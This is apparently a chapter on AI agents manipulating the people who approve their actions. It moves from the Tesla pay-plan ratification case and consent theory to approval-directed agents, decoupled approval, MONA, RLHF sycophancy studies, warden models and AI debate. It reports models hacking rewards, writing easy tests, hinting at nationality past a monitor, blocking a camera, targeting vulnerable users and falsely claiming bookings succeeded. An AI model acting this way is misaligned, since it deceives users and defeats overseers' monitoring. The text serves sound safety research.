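In 2018, Tesla's board offered Elon Musk, the chief executive, share options worth up to about $56 billion if the company met a series of targets. Shareholders approved the plan with 73% of the votes cast, not counting those of Musk and his brother. A shareholder sued, and in January 2024 the Court of Chancery cancelled it. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025), the lower court found that Musk had controlled the process, although he held only 21.9% of the voting power, and saw no evidence of real bargaining over the size of the award. It also found that the company had not told shareholders about directors' conflicts of interest or flaws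 in the process.

Musk had met all the targets by the time Tesla asked its shareholders to "ratify" the cancelled plan in June 2024, and this time Tesla told them far more. According to its appeal brief (Tesla, 2025), it gave them the plan's terms, an account of the negotiations, a 40-page report from a special committee and the court's own 200-page opinion criticising the plan. The committee, which by then had a single member, warned that a replacement of similar size could bring an accounting charge of more than $25 billion, compared with the $2.3 billion Tesla had already recorded for the original. Of the disinterested shares voted, 72% were in favour. Vanguard, a large investor that had opposed the plan in 2018, supported it now that it could see the results.

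In December 2024, the Court of Chancery gave the vote no effect. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Rejects Musk's Reasons to Revise Ruling on Tesla Pay Plan* (2024) quotes the court's four grounds, two of which were about timing. A party can't overturn a verdict with evidence it creates after the trial, and it must raise ratification as a defence before the verdict. The court was worried about where Tesla's argument would lead. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court of Chancery finds that stockholder ratification following adverse judgment* reports that the court understood Tesla to mean that disloyal transactions "can be put to a stockholder vote at any time for any purpose".

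Another ground was that a vote alone cannot ratify a deal with a conflicted controller. Young Conaway (2024), a Delaware law firm, explains that such a deal had to depend from the outset on approval by both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders. The timing matters for the same reason as in the example of the three plans, where most of the protection came from deterrence. A controller who knows in advance that others can refuse has a reason to offer better terms. A vote six years later can't change how anyone bargained. (Delaware's legislature relaxed the rule in March 2025, and for most such deals either form of approval is now enough.)

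The court's last ground was that Tesla's statement to shareholders contained several material misstatements. Tesla replied that the court had objected only to the company's claim that the vote could be legally effective. Even if that is right, the objection has some force, because shareholders can know everything about a pay plan and still be misinformed about what a yes vote will do. For this reason, the Venice Commission wants voters to know the legal effect of their answer.

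The court didn't decide whether the vote was coerced. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Implications of Tornetta v. Musk II for Executive Compensation* (2025) suggests that a shareholder vote on the pay of such a powerful chief executive may never count as fully informed and uncoerced. That seems too sweeping, but the shareholders did have a poor alternative to voting yes, because a no vote could have led to either a far larger accounting charge or a dispute with Musk.

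The Delaware Supreme Court restored the plan in December 2025 because it found that cancellation was the wrong remedy, not because of the vote. Cancelling a deal should return both sides to where they started, which was impossible because Musk had already done the work and would have gone unpaid for it. The plaintiff received only nominal damages. According to Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*, the justices had "varying views on liability", so they chose the narrowest of three possible routes. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) confirms that they left open whether shareholders had effectively ratified the plan.

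The case therefore doesn't establish that an informed vote can repair a flawed approval. It suggests that a flawed approval may be enough for an act to stand if the act becomes too hard to undo before anyone successfully challenges it, and an AI agent can act much faster than a court.

### Approval by someone the influence has changed

Tesla's shareholders had an ordinary reason to see the plan differently in 2024, because they knew how it had turned out. An approver may also change her mind because an agent has changed what she values. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele imagines Beth, who works less than her colleague Ann because she cares more about other things. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly make Beth as devoted to work as Ann is. Beth then reflects carefully on her new life and approves of it. But her approval can't show that the brainwashing was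 acceptable, because the brainwashing produced it.

One answer is to count only the earlier self. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young Russian nobleman who plans to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. He fears his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. If only the earlier self counts, she must keep that promise even if he has since learned something that would have changed his mind originally. An approver needs more freedom than that, since she may find a fault in a plan after approving it. It can also be hard to find an earlier self whom the agent hadn't already influenced.

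Requiring a yes from both selves solves the first of these problems, because the later self can still refuse. In the example of the three plans, suppose the approver answers once on a neutral description, before the agent has influenced her, and again afterwards. However persuasive the agent is, the harmful plan H then passes at most 5% of the time. H is worth at most 0.50 to the agent, and the doubtful plan D at most 0.75. The safe plan S passes at least 94% of the time and is worth at least 0.94, so the agent proposes S. But the rule also blocks changes people would be glad of later, like the bored teenager's love of music.

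The law of ratification involves a loosely similar choice. DeMott notes that American law requires only that the principal had legal capacity when she ratified the act, while English and Scots law also require that she had it when the agent acted. But someone can have capacity at both times even if her values changed greatly in between.

The remaining answer is to tell the later self exactly how she was influenced and ask whether she still agrees. John Christman proposed a related test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted the way it developed, had she paid attention to it. The test works well when the influence depended on hiding something. If the judge learns that the prosecutor secretly ran his investigation twice, she acquits. But Beth may learn everything about the brainwashers and be grateful to them. Christman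 also requires that the influence hasn't impaired the person's ability to reflect, but Beth now reflects as clearly as Ann does.

Asking Beth before the influence begins would avoid this problem only if someone can predict how the influence will change her. Nobody could have asked the lonely user about his conversion when he joined the choir, because neither he nor the AI expected it.

### A vote to hand power to AI

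This kind of influence could also change a whole electorate. Suppose a country votes on giving an AI system permanent control of its public spending. The system has advised most citizens every day for ten years, and it advises them to vote yes. It says nothing false, and 70% vote yes.

This could happen in two ways. In the first, the system tells the truth selectively. It has run the budgets of twenty towns but describes only the seventeen that did well. In the second, it describes all twenty and answers every question fairly, but ten years of its advice have gradually led people to care less about governing themselves, perhaps without the system ever aiming at that.

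| Test | Does the yes count after selective truth? | Does the yes count after slow influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | No, if the three towns are material | Probably, unless the influence made the choice involuntary |
| Misrepresentation | No, if the account implied there were no failures | Yes |
| Presumed undue influence | Not without evidence of a free decision | Not without evidence of a free decision |
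| Fully informed, uncoerced vote | No, if the three towns are material | Yes, unless a no has become too costly |
| Earlier self only, or both selves | Yes, if the earlier self also heard only about the successes | No, if the earlier self would have refused |
| Endorsement with full knowledge | No, if voters change their minds on learning of the three towns | Yes, if they approve of how they have changed |

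Selective truth is the easier problem, because most of the tests invalidate the yes once somebody discovers the three towns. Until then, the vote looks sound, and the system has the best access to the missing results. Slow influence passes most of the tests even when everyone knows all the facts about the proposal. Comparing voters' views with those they held ten years ago could expose it, but that requires a reliable record, and some of today's voters were children then. Sweden's parliament can change the constitution only by passing the same text twice, with a general election in between. That gives people time to reconsider, but influence that began long before the first vote could affect both votes.

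Presumed undue influence works best here, because it depends on the relationship and the size of the request. Citizens trust the system, and a request for permanent control of public spending calls for an explanation. Whoever defends the vote would have to show that people had decided freely, with independent advice. That may be very hard if the country's economists, journalists and judges have been consulting the same system for ten years. The presumption might also never arise if the system gained control one small budget at a time.

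Even a vote that passed every test would bind the 30% who voted no and people born later. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person may not sell himself into slavery, because freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". His argument applies with more force to a majority that gives away other people's future choices along with its own. If the country instead gave the system control for four years and kept the practical ability to take it back, voters who regretted their decision could reverse it without proving that anyone had manipulated them.

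## Agents designed to choose what the approver would rate highest

Regular votes on taking power back would still leave the AI system with a reason to influence each vote. Most of the agents discussed so far have goals of their own, and a no from the approver gets in the way of those goals. A designer could try to remove the reason to influence the approver by building an approval-directed agent, which has no separate goal and picks whichever action it expects the approver to rate highest.

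The example of the three plans shows how much this could help. The agent in that example valued the harmful plan H so highly that a chance of approval just above 9.5% made H worth proposing. An agent that considers only approval would propose H only if it looked better than every other plan, including the safe plan S. Even when the agent writes the descriptions, S is more likely to be approved than H, at 99% against 60%.

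### Hugh and Arthur

In a 2014 essay, reprinted as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes an agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate an action from 0 to 1 if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Hugh doesn't actually have to rate anything, so he can oversee many agents at once. The imagined Hugh can also have assistants, powerful computers or the benefit of hindsight. Christiano still thinks that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him, in case Arthur has misjudged what Hugh wants.

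Arthur differs from an agent that acts to get high ratings. Suppose Hugh, on reflection, would rate an accurate report 0.8 and a campaign of flattery 0.1, but would rate everything 1 once the flattery had worked on him. An agent that seeks high ratings would flatter him to get the 1. Arthur writes the report because Hugh would rate it higher on reflection.

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, which also limits what Arthur can achieve. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. Christiano suggests that Hugh could instead rate Arthur's small decisions about which lines of play to examine, which might let Arthur play better than Hugh.

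Christiano also expects mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur works carelessly, but it doesn't pursue a wrong goal when Hugh resists. Someone should soon notice the problem, unless Hugh has approved actions that conceal it.

The approver must also choose the rating scale carefully. Suppose Arthur, the agent, thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh, the approver, knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. Christiano suggests that Hugh either approve of crossing only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe, or rate a disastrous crossing far below a needless detour. If Hugh rated the disastrous crossing −1,000 and the needless detour 0.9, crossing would have an expected rating of about −9 and Arthur would take the detour.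 An approver who can answer only yes or no cannot express how much worse one mistake is than the other.

### Approval for each step of reasoning

An agent that searches for the highest rating will find Hugh's mistakes as well as good ideas. Suppose Hugh rates 999 out of 1,000 actions correctly, and the best of them gets 0.9. He doesn't understand the remaining action, which is harmful, and would give it 1. Arthur then takes the harmful action every time. A wide enough search might also find an action whose description alone would persuade Hugh to approve it.

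For this reason, Christiano wants Arthur's internal steps to be approval-directed as well. Arthur would perform a calculation because Hugh would approve of it, rather than because it leads to a high rating. Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for actions that he would misjudge, so Arthur wouldn't run one. Arthur can't choose every calculation this way, since working out what Hugh would approve of is itself a calculation, so at the lowest level it follows its program.

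The proposal makes each judgement smaller but requires many more of them, and Hugh can misjudge a step of reasoning just as he can misjudge an action. Christiano considers the most important open question to be whether anyone can build an intelligent agent of this kind without goals arising inside it. In the essay, he doubted that developers could get one by searching among many possible systems for those that score well in tests, because a system might score well while pursuing something else. He later came to think such a search could probably work. The question matters because current training methods are searches of this kind.

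*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) raises the more basic objection that training a model to maximise a person's approval directly rewards it for fooling that person. The model could win approval with ideas that sound convincing but are bad. If their faults take years to appear, the method will seem to work until then. Hubinger mentions a variant in which the person scores an answer by how closely it matches what she would have done before seeing it. Being persuasive then raises an answer's score much less, but so does being better than what she would have done.

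### An overseer whose views drift

Someone who thinks about a question for a very long time may end up with different priorities. Christiano worries that the imagined Hugh might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced he is living in a simulation. Arthur would then follow the ratings of someone the real Hugh disagrees with. Definitions of manipulation based on ideal reflection have the same problem.

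Christiano responds by imagining that the overseer thinks for much less time, such as a few hours at a desk under completely normal conditions. If Arthur later needs a wiser overseer, developers can make the change in small steps, which are easier to predict, and use their existing assistants to check each one.

Limiting the imagined Hugh to a short reflection limits how much his views can change, but the real Hugh's views can also change over time. If he has taken Arthur's advice for a year, his imagined few hours of thought start from his current views, which that advice may have shaped. Arthur could consult Hugh as he was before they met, but someone would have to bring that earlier Hugh up to date, and the briefing could influence him.

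Christiano also conceded that Arthur may need an extremely capable overseer to be as useful as an agent with its own goal, and that examples of Hugh's ratings may not be enough to teach Arthur what approval means. He was cautiously optimistic about both problems.

### Rating one action while carrying out another

Developers usually have to train agents on ratings that people have actually given, and an agent may be able to affect those ratings. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied he is. Training on his answers could teach the assistant to make him easier to satisfy.

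If someone rates each proposal before the agent acts on it, the action can't affect its own rating. But the agent then has to wait for a person at every step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait. At each step, the agent chooses two actions independently, using the same policy. It carries out one and submits the other for rating, and training uses only that rating.

Suppose an honest action has a true rating of 1 and a tampering action has a true rating of 0, but carrying out the tampering action adds 5 to whatever rating the system records at that step.

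| Action carried out | Recorded rating if the proposal is honest | Recorded rating if the proposal is tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 6 | 5 |

In ordinary training, the agent is rated on the action it has just carried out. It gets 1 for honesty and 5 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, all four combinations of proposed and executed action occur, and the honest proposal scores 1 more than the tampering one whichever action is executed. If the agent tampers half the time, honest proposals average 3.5 and tampering proposals 2.5. The agent therefore learns to be honest, although nobody has detected or punished the tampering.

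The general proof is short. In a given situation, let π(k) be the probability that the agent proposes action k, let δ(k) be that proposal's true rating, and let c be the amount that the action carried out adds to the record. A common training method, policy gradient, changes the agent after each rating in proportion to

(δ(k) + c) × ∇log π(k),

where ∇log π(k) is the direction of change that makes proposal k more likely. The average change is

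E[δ(k) × ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)].

The part containing c splits into a product because the agent chooses k independently of the action that determines c. The last factor is zero because probabilities always add up to 1, so making one proposal more likely makes others less likely, and these effects cancel out on average. Only the part with the true ratings remains, so on average the agent learns as if it had never tampered. In ordinary training, c is large precisely when k is tampering, so the part containing c doesn't split this way.

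Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. A small apple was worth 1 point, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10. The system stored each rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw.

| Training method | Rounds with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
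| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The penalty failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector often missed. Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. With a different learning method, decoupled approval reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

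Most of the improvement, the fall from 78% to 18%, came before decoupling. It accompanied a change shared by both approval methods in the table, which train the agent to consider only the rating of its next action, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning counts everything it might gain later. The experiment also used an unusually good approver, a program that had already learned to play the game well. A person would find the task harder because she would have to judge actions without ever seeing their results.

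### When the proposal itself persuades

The proof assumes that tampering raises the ratings of all proposals equally. Suppose instead that the increase of 5 comes from the tampering proposal's persuasive wording. The approver then adds 5 to her rating whenever she reads that proposal and nothing when she reads an honest one.

| Action carried out | Recorded rating if the proposal is honest | Recorded rating if the proposal is tampering |
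|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 5 |
| Tampering | 1 | 5 |

Tampering now scores 4 higher in both rows, so making the two choices independent no longer helps. Any persuasive advantage above 1 would be enough to make tampering score higher in both. Uesato and colleagues call such proposals "self-aggrandizing actions" and say that the assumption excluding them is too strong for many real settings. They suspect that some protection would remain if the agent rarely chose such actions, but they haven't proved it.

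Decoupled approval therefore protects against an altered record, or against flattery that makes the approver more generous towards every proposal, but not against a sales pitch for one plan. Slow influence could be of either kind. An agent that made a manager less strict in general would gain nothing in training, but one that convinced her that backups were a waste of time would raise the ratings of plans without backups.

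Even tampering that raises all ratings is dangerous if the approver accepts every proposal rated above a fixed threshold. If the threshold were 4, tampering that added 5 to every rating would get both the honest and the tampering proposal approved. Decoupling ranks the honest proposal above the tampering one during training, but it doesn't keep the tampering one below the threshold.

### Looking one step ahead

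An agent can also act now to win approval later. In the Google DeepMind paper *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to remove this incentive. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", targets reward hacking that takes more than one step. They use "reward hacking" to mean behaviour that scores highly but that the designer wouldn't want.

The two training methods maximise different sums:

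- Ordinary reinforcement learning: the reward now + all the rewards the agent expects to receive later.
- MONA: the reward now + the approver's forecast of how useful the action will be later.

The forecast lets the agent prepare for the future, but only in ways whose purpose the approver can see. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which earns points for passing them. The approver gives thorough tests 0.9 and easy ones 0.8. The program will later score 0.4 on the thorough tests or 1.0 on the easy ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, giving 1.3 for thorough tests and 1.8 for easy ones, so the agent writes easy tests. When choosing tests under MONA, the agent counts only the approver's ratings, so it writes thorough ones. This works even if the approver doesn't notice that easy tests would inflate the program's score, as long as they rate the thorough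 tests slightly higher.

One of the paper's experiments closely resembles this example. After ordinary training, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, wrote tests that were correct but too simple, then wrote programs that passed them without solving the whole problem. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but did better on thorough tests it hadn't seen.

In another experiment, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through its tone, which the monitor didn't detect. It wrote favourably about a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and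 expenses of $61,113. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it warned that her very small margin needed careful consideration. The model trained with MONA didn't use nationality, and scored about as well as possible without it.

The last experiment used a simple game, Camera Dropbox, in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so that they could score with both, but the MONA agent didn't.

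MONA may also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that its approver can't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be very unlikely to produce such a move. In 2025 they judged that existing systems probably didn't need MONA, which they intend for systems whose plans people can no longer check.

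### Where the forecast comes from

MONA works only if the forecast doesn't depend on the actual results of the agent's action. Farquhar and colleagues tried replacing the forecast in the loan experiment with a real result. A fixed copy of the model read the rewritten application and made a decision, and the first step received credit if the decision was right. The agent soon learned to hint at nationality in a way the copy picked up, and the cheating returned.

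This is awkward for approvers, because checking a forecast against results seems like the obvious way to improve it. The paper ranks several compromises by safety. The safest is for the approver to predict how she would finish the task herself and ask whether the agent's action would help. She could also delegate the forecast to experts or a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. But traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score, and not mention that the agent was cheating.

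Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested forecasts that a program had learned from examples. In the original results, the agent cheated in 91.5% of games after ordinary training, but with MONA and perfect approval it never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%. With Heath's best learned approver, the agent was not observed cheating either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

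That could mean the learned approver was safe but too weak to teach the task, or that the agent never became competent enough to cheat. Heath's best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he ran most versions only once. The results don't show whether the cheating would return with longer training.

### Persuasion within a single step

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later ratings, but it still has an incentive to influence the rating it is about to receive, for instance by making the approver think an action will turn out well. MONA therefore can't prevent sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear instead of the truth. Letting the agent explain its action can help the approver understand it, but the researchers note that this also makes single-step reward hacking more likely.

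They recommend making each step as large as an approver can judge accurately. A request to approve a long plan may be too large, because the agent can use everything it knows about persuasion in that one request. Smaller requests limit this, but a series of acceptable steps can still add up to a bad result, as happened with the three departments that voted on each change separately. MONA removes the incentive to plan such a series, but one could still arise by accident, or the agent could have acquired other motives elsewhere in its training.

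### What training on human ratings has done

Developers already use human approval to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. When each rating covers a single answer, RLHF is the one-step case that MONA does not address.

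Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training makes wrong answers harder to detect. They trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

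| Task and source of the training signal | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs people accepted before training | Wrong outputs people accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more accurate. The question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the students' few tests. The students spent slightly longer on programs written after training, so they hadn't become lazier.

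However, this evidence is now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they consider major bugs in the code, which made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. The study's large numbers therefore shouldn't be used to estimate what ordinary training does. In the ICLR Blogposts version, Chandna and colleagues say they don't dispute that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

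In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations lasted one or two turns and covered therapy, bookings, personal decisions and politics. The models behaved well in almost all cases at first, but soon learned to encourage users' harmful habits, agree with extreme political views and claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

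In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only 2% of the users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An agent trained on approvals from many managers at a company could likewise learn to be honest with careful managers and mislead careless ones, and the company's average results would look fine. Using paid raters is somewhat safer, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer.

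The defences that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the data, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. They also used a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking model then stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but learned to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

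Reading the models' reasoning wasn't a reliable check either, because the models almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. An approver who reads an agent's reasons could find similar excuses for whatever training has rewarded.

No real person took part in these conversations, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected problems. So the experiment shows that a model trained on ratings can learn to target a small minority, but it doesn't show how often this happens in commercial products.

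Some of the evidence on sycophancy comes from real people. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes how Sharma and colleagues analyzed Anthropic's data on which answers people preferred. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of preference. Both people and the models trained to predict their preferences sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

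Ratings aren't the only cause of sycophancy. Some researchers have found it in models before any training on human feedback, but others have not. *Locating Sycophancy* attributes part of this disagreement to the usual test, which counts how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. A model may change its answer because the objection has a large effect on it or because it wasn't very sure of its first answer. The paper finds that later training mainly changes how firmly a model holds its answers.

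Users may not notice the problem or may even like it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers higher and were more willing to use the system again, even though it had made their views more extreme and more certain. In other experiments, about personal conflicts, people trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased. An approver's satisfaction with an agent is therefore weak evidence that it advises her well.

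The position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) notes that OpenAI had to withdraw updates that made its chatbot too flattering, and blames training that aims for short-term approval. Researchers have begun to measure approval separately from results. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares four versions of an AI assistant, from objective to very sycophantic, on standard tests and with real users. It records what people think of each version, whether their opinions change, and how good their finished writing is. It cites an earlier experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help with a technical task made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions.

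## Approval procedures an agent cannot easily steer

Even if training doesn't remove an agent's reason to mislead its approver, the approval procedure can reduce the agent's control over what she sees and which question she answers. In the example of the three plans, keeping the harmful plan H's chance of approval below 9.5% was enough to make the agent prefer the safe plan S, so the procedure doesn't have to stop every harmful request.

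### Criteria and wording chosen in advance

Before she sees the agent's proposal, an approver can write down what an acceptable plan must do. A manager whose records the agent wants to move might require a tested backup and the results of every test. The agent then has less chance to convince her that backups don't matter, and it can't leave out a failed test without breaking her terms.

Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. This reduces anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and leaves a record others can check. Written criteria may also help an approver keep to a stricter standard than she would apply in the moment. The agent can still pick a plan that meets the criteria but harms her in a way she didn't foresee, and it often supplies the evidence that a plan meets them.

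Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, would also require the agent to say, for each important choice, what would have made it choose differently, in a form that someone else can test. The agent could say "I kept the newer version because the older one refers to a deleted service", since anyone can look for the reference, but not just "I kept the better version". In experiments that Lumbroso reviews, explanations made people more willing to accept an AI system's answers, whether or not the answers were right. People did better when they had a source to check or an inconsistency to notice. Only a few illustrative cases support the proposed rule itself.

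Someone other than the agent can also draft the request. The experiments on ballot wording suggest that this would help, but they don't show how much. The drafter should explain what happens if the request is refused and offer alternatives, because even a fair description of a single plan lets the agent choose which plan is considered. If the drafter knows only what the agent reports, the request will leave out whatever the agent left out, even if the wording is neutral.

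### A second source of information

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested whether a second AI system can protect people from an assistant that is trying to steer them. The 120 participants made four decisions with an AI assistant's help: whom to hire, which strategy to present to a board, where to invest, and which files a coding agent could use. In half of the conversations, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as gaining access to the user's entire home directory. The decision about files comes closer to a real permission request than the experiments on political opinions did. Some participants received private warnings from an older, weaker model that was reading the conversation.

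The assistant achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without the warnings and 30.4% of the time with them. That is a large improvement, but an agent that could get H approved 30% of the time would still prefer H to S. The adviser also saw only the conversation, so it could not have known about a failed test that nobody mentioned. An adviser that could check the records or rerun the tests itself should protect an approver better.

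### Persuaders with opposing interests

An adviser has a stronger reason to look for problems if it gains when the approver says no. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) extends the pair's earlier example of the prosecutor and the judge by adding a defence lawyer who always wants an acquittal. The judge then learns the truth about every defendant and convicts only the 30 in every 100 who are guilty, whereas the prosecutor alone could get 60 convictions.

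This happens because each lawyer can add to what the other reveals but cannot hide it. Suppose the prosecutor's evidence leaves the judge 50% sure of guilt. She would convict, so the defence lawyer loses nothing by running another test, and wins an acquittal if it points to innocence. If the evidence leaves her 40% sure, she would acquit, and the prosecutor has the same reason to keep testing. One of them can always gain from another test unless the judge is already certain.

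The result depends on the generous assumptions that tests are free and that each lawyer can run any test, including one that depends on the other's results. *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), by the same economists, shows that in general competition has no clear effect on disclosure. It identifies the condition under which rivals, whatever their goals, never reveal less than they would by colluding. Roughly, each persuader, acting alone, must be able to add any further information to what the others reveal.

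*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) shows that if the decision is yes or no and the persuaders want opposite answers, their tests reveal the truth in every equilibrium, even when the tests are independent of each other. This can fail if the persuaders have very few tests to choose from, which is roughly the position of an opponent who can read only the agent's own summary.

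Rivals also reveal less when they share an interest. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, a court must decide whether the CIA obtained a terrorist's confession legally or by torture. Both lawyers want to keep the answer from terrorist organisations, who could use it to train their members. If that matters enough to them, the judge may be left thinking there is a 75% chance the confession was legal, and neither lawyer will tell her more. Two AI systems from one developer might likewise both benefit if nobody learned of a fault they share.

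Several agents could instead compete by each proposing its own plan. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) finds that such rivals disclose more as their number grows, but disclose everything only as that number approaches infinity. One determined critic may therefore help an approver more than several competing proposals would.

### Debate between AI systems

In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and co-authors proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI system picks the winner. The method relies on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers some support, since the models it tested were most persuasive when they defended what they believed.

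The first experiments of debate with human judges were discouraging. In 2022, debates of one or two turns about a long text didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In a 2023 experiment, the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate helped in that experiment when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when they were GPT-4.

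Two newer experiments used stronger models. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose little-known scientific and technological developments as topics, and about half of their participants started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Both experiments compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer about half the time.

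| Experiment | Right answers before and after a debate | Right answers before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but a single adviser didn't. The average result for a single adviser understates the harm done when the adviser was wrong. When it argued against people who had started with the right answer about COVID-19, only 49% of their final answers were still right. Even with debate, people in the second experiment chose the wrong one of two statements 42% of the time, so their judgment is a poor basis for approving anything dangerous.

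Debaters can also win by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or lean on first impressions. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure reflects what a debater who looks for such tricks might achieve rather than what a typical one does. Only one side used these tricks, and an opponent who also used them might cancel some of the effect.

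It is less clear whether debate will keep working as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight game by Engels and colleagues. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the AI system, but all four games worked less often as the system grew stronger.

Debate can also serve as a training method. Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems using ratings from a weaker AI judge. When the judge saw only the model's solutions, its ratings kept rising while the solutions got worse. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the ratings reliable for much longer and raised the model's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

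In early trials, however, the critic beat nearly every solution by writing longer and longer critiques, which impressed the judge. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, and they acknowledge that this sometimes kept it from explaining itself clearly. An approver who wants an opposing advocate has to accept the same tradeoff, because a critic without a length limit can also sway the approver unduly.

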